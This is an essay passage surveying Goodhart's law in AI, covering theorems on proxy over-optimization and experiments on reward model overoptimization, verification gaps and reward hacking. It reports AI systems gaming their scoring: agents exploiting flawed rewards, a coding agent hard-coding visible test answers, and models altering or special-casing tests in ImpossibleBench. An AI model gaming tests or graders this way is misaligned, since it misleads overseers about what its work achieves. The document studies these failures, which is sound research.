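In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a remark about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how badly a measure fails when someone selects only the options that score highest on it. They look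 at the correlation between the measure and the goal among those options.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero very slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation stays clearly positive until the agent is picking the best of roughly 5 × 10²¹ options. Even then, the expected true value keeps rising as the agent selects harder, as it did for the foundation.

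The result is different if the error follows a power law, where the chance of an error larger than x falls only as fast as some power of x. If the goal has thinner tails than the error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between the measure and the goal can become negative among the top scorers, in which case further selection does harm. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all options. A measure with a correlation of 0.99 would be safe only for picking the top 14 per cent or more. Picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

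Suppose the foundation replaces its reviewer with a program that scores 999 proposals out of 1,000 exactly right. On the remaining one, a glitch adds at least 10 points, and the chance that it adds more than x points is 10/x.

| Proposals | Winner's expected value | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.85 |

With 100 proposals, there is usually no glitch and the foundation does very well. With 10,000, there are about ten glitches, and the proposal with the largest one wins. Its true value is little better than a random proposal's. If glitches were ten times rarer, the foundation could search about ten times as many proposals before the same thing happened. Accuracy therefore has to improve as fast as the search grows, whereas with normal errors a small improvement was enough.

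Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If V and X are independent, then under certain conditions

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

which means that options with extremely high scores are on average no better than options in general. The conditions are that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential (roughly, when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it), and that very large values of V are sufficiently rarer than very large values of X. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the agent does no worse than if it had picked at random.

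By contrast, they also prove that if the error is independent of V and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as t rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay on the same theorems, explains the difference. In a normal distribution, which has light tails, fewer than 1 per cent of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A very high total of value and error is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high value and a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a huge error can easily be much larger still, so a very high total usually consists almost entirely of error.

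One precaution is to penalize an agent for departing from behaviour that people already trust. Developers do this when they train language models to score well on a reward model, a program that has learned to predict human ratings. They measure how far the new behaviour P departs from the old behaviour Q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

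Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores have heavy tails. Suppose that under the old behaviour the chance of an output scoring above x is 1/x³. If an agent produced outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average score would rise by more than 10, and its KL divergence from the old behaviour would be about 0.15. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average would again rise by more than 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. The agent can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an extremely high score.

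The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. Other researchers have still measured over-optimization in such models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors depend on the true value.

### Errors that depend on the option

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that independence is implausible in the cases people worry about. Smiling faces are usually a good sign that people are happy, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. A weak search stays among ordinary situations, where the proxy works, while a strong one may find situations like the world of dummies, where it fails.

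Even when errors have light tails, pursuing the proxy harder may not keep raising true value if the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose errors average zero at every true value. For options within one standard deviation of the average, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other options the proxy is exactly right. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because options whose true value is that high are much rarer. However high the score, the agent can't expect a true value above about 1.

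The outcome is worse if the least valuable options have the most erratic scores. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), no option is worth less than 0, and errors tend to be larger the closer an option's value is to 0. Options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.01, and this average falls towards 0 as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where value has no minimum, and selecting harder makes the expected true value fall without limit. The errors in their case average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but the errors for the worst options have the thickest tails.

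An agent would therefore like to know what its largest errors look like before it searches hard. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't find this out, because they would have to compare the proxy with a goal that nobody can write down. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, the paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimize these systems. It also argues that harm is plausibly the default, because errors can grow in every respect the proxy leaves unconstrained, but acknowledges that the theorems it relies on cover only specific distributions.

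An agent that doesn't know the breaking point has good reason to be cautious, though the breaking point may not be near. It might estimate the breaking point by testing its proxy on options whose true value it knows. To be 95 per cent sure that glitches affect fewer than one option in a million, it would need about three million tests without a glitch, and the tested options would have to resemble the ones its search will find. An agent that can't check its goal may know the true value of options only in easy cases, or not at all.

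### Leaving out part of the goal

A proxy can also go wrong by omitting part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

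Suppose the system starts with 4 each of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. It first uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each. This brings the total to 19.7, close to the best possible total of 20, which requires 5 of each. But the system can still increase its proxy by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

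Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general under the following assumptions:

- True utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
- There is a limit on resources, and having more of any attribute always uses more of them.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it can't fall.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

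If the agent's changes bring the world to a stable state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

Their main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any utility level, however low, the agent eventually brings the true utility down to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this result to hold for all incomplete proxies.

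How much harm this does depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. The website's users lose only about 2 points because well-being can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −1,000, and lowering it still freed resources, they could lose almost everything they care about. The theorem also assumes that the agent always gains by sacrificing an omitted attribute, but a dairy farmer who cares only about milk still has a reason to keep the cows healthy, at least until there is a cheaper way to produce milk.

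### How much information does a safe proxy need?

A designer might try to include everything that matters in the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate how much information this takes. Their designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message of k bits about r*, and the agent builds a proxy r̂ from this message. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy, or plan of action, is to lead to each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected r̂. Its world model and search are perfect, so the only flaw is in its proxy.

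Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if the expected reward falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy that uses no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but harmless. A humanoid robot that moved its joints this way would probably fall over and lie there. The lower baseline, V̄, is the best expected reward from maximizing a function that contains no information about r*. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximized an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the whole world, and they assume that V̄ is near zero and far below V₀.

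Their theorem sets a minimum for the mutual information I(r*; r̂), which is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward function. If the agent avoids catastrophe, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D(V†, q),

where D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. Here q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the reward from that arbitrary maximization. The number a measures attainability. For any outcome, we can ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, and a is the highest such probability.

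In a toy version of the argument, an outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. The designer has to describe at least one safe outcome, which takes many bits if safe outcomes are rare. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent can reach each one with probability a, the designer has to describe about 1/a safe outcomes before the agent is likely to be able to reach one of them.

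Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants an expected reward of at least 0.5. The minimum is then about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But for an AI system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the message might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

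These figures depend on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues name this as a limitation. In reality, an agent that learns its designer doesn't want to flood one town can infer something about other towns. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, but still assume the groups are independent of one another. They argue that generalizing from one outcome to similar ones wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

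That argument doesn't cover a general principle such as "don't injure people", which applies to a vast number of groups at once. The theorem is about how much must be specified when values have no common pattern. How much less human values would require depends on how much of a pattern they have and how much of that pattern the agent already understands.

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that chooses among the policies that look best without any information. The agent picks each of these policies with a probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the policy's expected proxy score, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. When λ is 0, the agent ignores the proxy, and a larger λ means more optimization pressure. If some of these policies can turn out better than others, then for any limit on the number of bits, however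 small, some proxy within that limit and some λ above 0 give an expected reward higher than V₀.

So even a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. But the theorem only proves that suitable proxies and values of λ exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and the improvement may be tiny.

### What computing cannot add

In this model, an agent can't make up for a short message by thinking harder, because anything it computes from k bits contains at most k bits of information about the goal. Computing can still make that information much more useful. Suppose an executor must look after a dead woman's garden as she would have liked, with only her letters as a guide. The executor might compare the letters with local frost dates and the plants' needs, and work out a great deal that she never wrote down. But if the letters are equally consistent with her preferring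 roses or vegetables, rereading them won't settle which she preferred.

Greater capability can help when a goal is uncheckable only because the calculation is long. The table of walking times between Korean bars already determined the shortest tour, and the Waterloo team only had to compute it. But the charity that receives identical reports from a real clinic and a forger needs an inspector, because a faster computer can't tell which report is true.

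The foundation's errors may come from both sources. Suppose more computing removes all the error except a part caused by facts nobody has gathered, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The foundation can then get 2.90 from 1,000 proposals and about 4.35 from a million. The larger pool gives a better result, but the shortfall also rises, from 0.34 to 0.51.

Computing also lets an agent correct for errors it knows about. Suppose the reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar kinds of project and 2 for novel ones. The expected true value is 80 per cent of the score for a familiar project but only 20 per cent for a novel one, so a familiar project that scores 2 is a better choice than a novel one that scores 5. Similarly, a foundation that knows about the glitches can ignore implausibly high scores and get about 3.85 from 10,000 proposals.

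Suppose an agent's proxy is the expected true value of each option given everything it knows, and its prior probabilities are right. Then the option it picks is worth its proxy value on average, and having more options can't make the agent worse off in expectation. Catastrophic Goodhart happens to agents that treat an option's score as its true value without adjusting for error in the score.

This also applies to the agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. That agent judges outcomes only by a proxy that was complete before it learned about its environment, so it can't use the fact that uninformed policies usually turn out fine. An agent that used this fact would do at least as well as V₀ on average, because it could always choose the uninformed policy.

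Capability therefore protects an agent that knows how its proxy fails. But the agent needs realistic probabilities for errors it may never have seen, and working out the expected true value of every option may be intractable. It also has to search for the option with the best corrected estimate, and if the correction contains mistakes, the search can select an option whose value they overstate.

### Searching deeper with the same evaluator

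Game-playing programs are a simple case in which search improves while the evaluator stays the same. A typical chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a quick score, and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. This method is called minimax.

In real games, looking further ahead usually helps. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, cites several studies that found a strong correlation between deeper search and better play. But in the early 1980s, Dana Nau, Judea Pearl and others studied artificial games in which deeper search made the program more likely to choose a wrong move, an effect they called game-tree pathology.

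Looking ahead can do harm because minimax combines the evaluator's errors. Suppose the evaluator independently misjudges each position 10 per cent of the time, mistaking a win for a loss or the reverse. If a player has two moves and both lose, the program scores the position as a win whenever the evaluator misjudges at least one of them, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If both moves win, the program misses the win only when the evaluator misjudges both, which happens 1 per cent of the time. Looking ahead makes the first kind of error more likely and the second less likely. In the artificial games, the harmful effect can outweigh the helpful one.

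Nau and colleagues later found that pathology is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they did not find it widespread in real games, although it can occur in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. In most real games, a position that is good for one player tends to lead to other good positions for that player.

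A better evaluator can stop deeper search from making play worse. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse with the evaluator that recognized wins only at the end of the game, but not with the one that recognized some wins earlier.

### Revising the proxy along the way

In most of the harmful results above, the agent keeps maximizing the same proxy. An agent that has the underlying goal can change its proxy when it finds a fault. Engineers who give a machine a proxy may not be able to change it in time, and the machine may have no reason to change it for them.

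Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much revision can achieve in their model. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the amount of utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. When the website has 5.8 each of revenue and engagement but only 4 each of diversity and well-being, the last two are more sensitive, so the designers should switch the proxy to those. If the proxy always consists of the most sensitive attributes, and the system doesn't waste resources, then small improvements in the proxy also improve the true utility. This requires the system to change the world slowly enough for the designers to keep up. If the system also holds the omitted attributes constant, and the designers choose each new pair of attributes well, the process converges to the best possible state. (These results assume diminishing returns and a well-behaved resource limit.)

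For this, the designers only need to judge whether a little more well-being would be worth a little less revenue, which is often much easier than calculating the total utility. For example, many parents can tell that another hour of homework would be a mistake, even if they couldn't define a good life for their child.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose another way to find faults, by testing the agent on unfamiliar requirements. Each requirement has a threshold for acceptable performance, and beating it earns nothing, so a self-driving car can't make up for hitting pedestrians by staying closer to the middle of its lane. If developers score violations of each requirement from 0 to 1, about 3,500 new requirements drawn from the same source as the training ones are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, how much worse the car does on new requirements than on old ones.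 The test can't reveal a fault that none of the possible requirements covers.

Marklund and colleagues also recommend continual revision, which lets an agent learn from its designer's reactions, ask questions when it is uncertain and pick up evidence about people's wishes from the world. This gets around the limit on the original message because the agent keeps receiving new information.

An agent that cannot check its goal can benefit in the same way if it is willing to revise its proxy and sees signs of failure in time to change course. A charity that finds its measure of school quality misleading can replace it the following year, but someone who sends a probe to a galaxy too distant for it to report back has no chance to correct a mistake.

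## What have experiments with AI systems shown?

Most of the relevant experiments give an AI system a score to maximize and then compare that score with what the designers wanted. As with the cow detector, the system acts on a proxy for the designers' goal. The results therefore show how closely proxies in general match goals as systems become more capable, but they are only indirect evidence about agents with uncheckable goals of their own.

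Experimenters need to know the right answer to measure how far a system falls short of a goal, so they choose goals they can check and hide the check from the system. No experiment can therefore measure the shortfall on a goal that nobody can ever check.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, some by exploiting loopholes in how they were scored. It argues that the newest models can make such failures worse. But accounts like these can't show whether failures become more common as capability grows, because nobody counts the systems that behaved as expected.

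### Improving the evaluator or the agent

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, whose count is a rough measure of its size. The goal was a high score from the gold model. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, meant to imitate the gold model.

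A language model was then optimized against a proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model wrote n answers and the one with the highest proxy score was selected. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changed the model to write answers with high proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the model's new behaviour and its original behaviour. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed

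R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to their data. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at the start, and β is how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. In the first formula, the gain peaks at α²/4β, when d is α/2β. By the time d reaches α/β, the model is no better than when it started. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. (That is a smaller step than it sounds, because it raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.)

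Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak for best-of-n sampling doubles. More data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Similarly, the executor could not replace new evidence about what the dead woman wanted by rereading her letters.

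Enlarging the model that wrote the answers, while keeping the same evaluator, had much less effect on the gap. A model with 6 billion parameters started out with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold score peaked at almost the same d for both models, and the difference between the proxy and gold scores was also similar.

This result is weak evidence about much stronger agents. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of agent and thought neither was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people rate highly and the answers they want.

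Gao and colleagues also used these formulas to estimate how much it would help to revise the proxy during training. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stages and collect fresh comparisons to train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score under reinforcement learning would rise by βd log k. They did not test this prediction.

They also found no simple rule for how the benefit grows with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach rose roughly in line with √log M. This held even after they added noise that changed a third of the comparisons.

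Their mathematical model gives the same rule. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent, and the amount of optimization, measured by KL divergence, should grow only with the logarithm of that number. Optimizing less than this gives up some improvement, and optimizing more risks making the answers worse.

The slow growth alone doesn't mean that the proxy stays poor, because even a foundation that could see the true value of every research proposal would gain less and less from each extra thousand proposals. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern, because log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well as √log M.

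### When larger agents did worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the proxy fixed and made the agent more capable. They wrote nine flawed scoring rules for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They then trained networks of different sizes on these rules and compared the results with the true reward. Under five of the nine rules, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and under four of those five it fell suddenly.

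In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp into highway traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

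Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the network could control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, more accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. The problem occurred even though most of the flawed rules correlated strongly with the true reward.

Some flawed rules did no harm. In the Atari game, one rule rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

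These networks had no information about what their designers wanted. A network that receives only the positions and speeds of nearby cars can't infer that the passengers want to get home. Language models can use a description of the task, and they have learned a lot about people from human writing. This may be why some later experiments find the opposite trend. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) became less common as models grew to 32 billion parameters. A better scoring rule reduced it further. The lowest rate, for the largest model with the better rule and clean data, was still 11.9 per cent.

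Language models have also shown the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a coding environment in which only models above a certain size hacked the reward. The models that did so also showed measurable signs that they could predict what the grader would accept. A smaller model may look well behaved only because it doesn't understand its grader well enough to exploit it, so a trend among such models is weak evidence of what larger ones will do.

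### Can a model judge its own answers?

A model that judges answers better than it writes them can improve by writing many answers and keeping the ones it rates highly. To measure this benefit, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and rate every answer. They then compared the accuracy of the answers the models kept with that of all the answers, and called the difference the generation-verification gap. A larger gap is good here, because it means the model's own judgment is a useful proxy for the truth.

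Models that already answer well have less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also calculated the gain as a share of the greatest possible gain. If keeping the best-rated answers raises accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, the model gains 10 of a possible 40 points, or a quarter. On mathematics problems, with suitable rating methods, this share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used to train the model. The smallest models gained nothing or became less accurate.

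Sudoku is a good test because a solution is much easier to check than to find. Song and colleagues used four-by-four puzzles. Only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, could use their own checking to improve. One of them raised its share of successful attempts from about 9 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even when checking a solution provably takes few steps, a model still has to carry out those steps correctly.

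Repeating the process soon stopped helping. The gap almost vanished after two or three rounds of training models on answers the models had rated highly, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognize answers that were rare but correct.

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found almost no gap at any model size. They suggested that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. All eight learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. With more training, most models' ability to produce answers caught up.

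Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on old stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor recognize the answer for facts that few sources mention. They could recognize but not produce it for facts with more coverage, and they could do both for the best-covered facts. So how well a model can check a fact depends on the evidence available to it as well as on its size.

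More evidence can also make a model worse at checking answers. When the researchers replaced the answer to a question about an invented fact in the training data, models switched to giving the new answer. But when asked to check answers, they often accepted both the new and old ones, because nothing in the data showed that the old one was now wrong.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

As a model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Song and colleagues tested this by having one model (the judge) rate another's (the writer's) answers. With the other model held fixed, the ratings helped more when the judge was more capable and less when the writer was more capable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same difficulty across 15 writers and 15 judges. Weak writers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong writers tended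 to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, caught errors in their own and each other's work on difficult mathematics. All three found errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, the easiest to catch. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself.

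To keep catching the same share of a writer's mistakes, a judge has to improve as the writer does, much as a proxy has to become more accurate as a search gets stronger. The rising relative gap in mathematics suggests that a judge can keep up this way. A person or program that doesn't improve will miss a growing share of the mistakes as the writer gets better.

Training can also make a model a better judge without making it larger. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so, and that they also became better at checking other models' solutions.

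Separate reward models also vary for reasons besides size. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight, with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other exploited a weakness common in graders. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68 to 84 per cent. Each model did poorly against at least one kind of exploit, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds. The models came from different families and had different training, so this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that size helps when the data stay the same. But it does mean a developer can't assume that a larger grader is safer.

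### Proof checkers and test suites

Machine-checked proofs largely remove the problem of subtle mistakes. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formally written proof follows from fixed rules. As with the computer-checked Busy Beaver proof, it doesn't matter how the author found the proof or how persuasive it looks. A more capable agent that searches harder for proofs that pass the checker will prove more theorems. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what people meant.

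*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good checker. It must accept only true answers, checking must take far less work than producing an answer, and a system trained to satisfy it must not be able to get false answers accepted. The paper argues that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three. It claims that every substitute used elsewhere, including human raters and learned judges, fails under enough optimization. The experiments by Gao and colleagues, which it cites, support this claim for reward models that stay fixed but don't establish it for graders that developers keep revising.

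Running a program on a particular input reliably shows what it does with that input, but a developer usually wants a program that works on inputs nobody has tried. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They gave AI coding agents written specifications for 30 programs, ranging from about 1,500 lines of code to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the features in combination. For example, the visible tests for a database might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The specification required everything in the hidden tests, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

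Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden ones, so they had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models had one. The gap also grew with the size of the software, though size predicted it only loosely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code didn't reliably narrow the gap, and sometimes widened it.

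Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent that tries to build a complete kernel and can't make the parts work together may get the same scores as one that writes code only to pass the tests. Some agents clearly did write code only to pass the tests, including one that stored the answers to the visible tests instead of computing them. In both cases, the visible score overstates how well the software works. Stronger models do better on a given project, but people also trust them with larger projects, so the gap may not shrink in everyday use.

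### Do stronger models cheat more?

In ordinary coding tasks it can be hard to tell cheating from failure, and audits have found that some benchmarks contain faulty tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately changed tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A correct program would then fail, so any model that passed must have cheated, for example by altering the tests or treating them as special cases.

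More capable models generally cheated more often. GPT-5, the best of them at ordinary tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks adapted from real software projects. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The rate of cheating also depended heavily on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of one set of shorter programming puzzles. On another set, it cheated 92 per cent of the time with loose instructions and 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. These changes in wording made no significant difference to the models' performance on ordinary tasks. On the software projects, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but a similar option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

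These rates reflect both a model's tendency to cheat and its ability to do so. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as honest, so cheating could appear to rise with capability even if all models were equally inclined to try. The effect of the instructions also suggests that some models misjudged which of two conflicting demands mattered more. Greater capability made it possible for models to satisfy a bad test but did not determine whether they would.

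Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, if the scoring counts the cheating as a success. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on a benchmark of research engineering.

### Research without a test

Many research questions have no test that a program could run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to run the model and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

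The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers and got useful feedback. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unused.

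The main obstacle here was writing a good paper, rather than recognizing a bad one. The AI reviews that the agents used as a proxy were roughly right, but the agents still couldn't write a paper that satisfied those reviews. For a goal like this, better checking may not help much without better ideas. Two papers are too few to show how common this is, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The study also didn't compare weaker and stronger models, so it can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

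### Random and systematic errors

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a systematic error. If it instead reads a little high on some days and a little low on others, the error is random, and averaging several readings can reduce it. Similarly, an AI system makes systematic errors if it consistently pursues the wrong goal and random errors if it pursues no goal consistently.

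Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of language models in this way. They asked each question at least 30 times and used the formula

error = bias² + variance,

where the bias measures how far the typical answer is from the right one and the variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. They then calculated the share of the error that came from variance.

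The longer models reasoned, the more random their errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random as those of smaller models or more random, although that trend was noisy.

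Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly good news for an agent with a goal it cannot check, because it could reduce random errors by combining several attempts. In their experiments, combining attempts made errors less random.

The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 5 is systematic, and a larger model has an error of 4, of which 1 is systematic. The random share has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, though both kinds of error have fallen. The small systematic part may matter most for an agent that searches hard, because averaging never removes it.

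Most of these tests also used questions with known answers, where a systematic error is a wrong answer that the model keeps giving, which need not come from a wrong goal. In the coding experiments, which are closer to the case that worries people, agents passed the visible tests very consistently, but their results on the hidden tests varied. Whether errors are random or systematic therefore seems to depend on what a system was trained for and what it can observe, as well as on how capable it is.

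### Which comparisons are fair?

To isolate the effect of capability, an experiment has to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, and Pan and colleagues varied only the size of the agent. Song and colleagues paired different writers and judges and changed one member of the pair at a time, though models in the same family can differ in training as well as size. Hägele and colleagues compared models from one family on the same questions.

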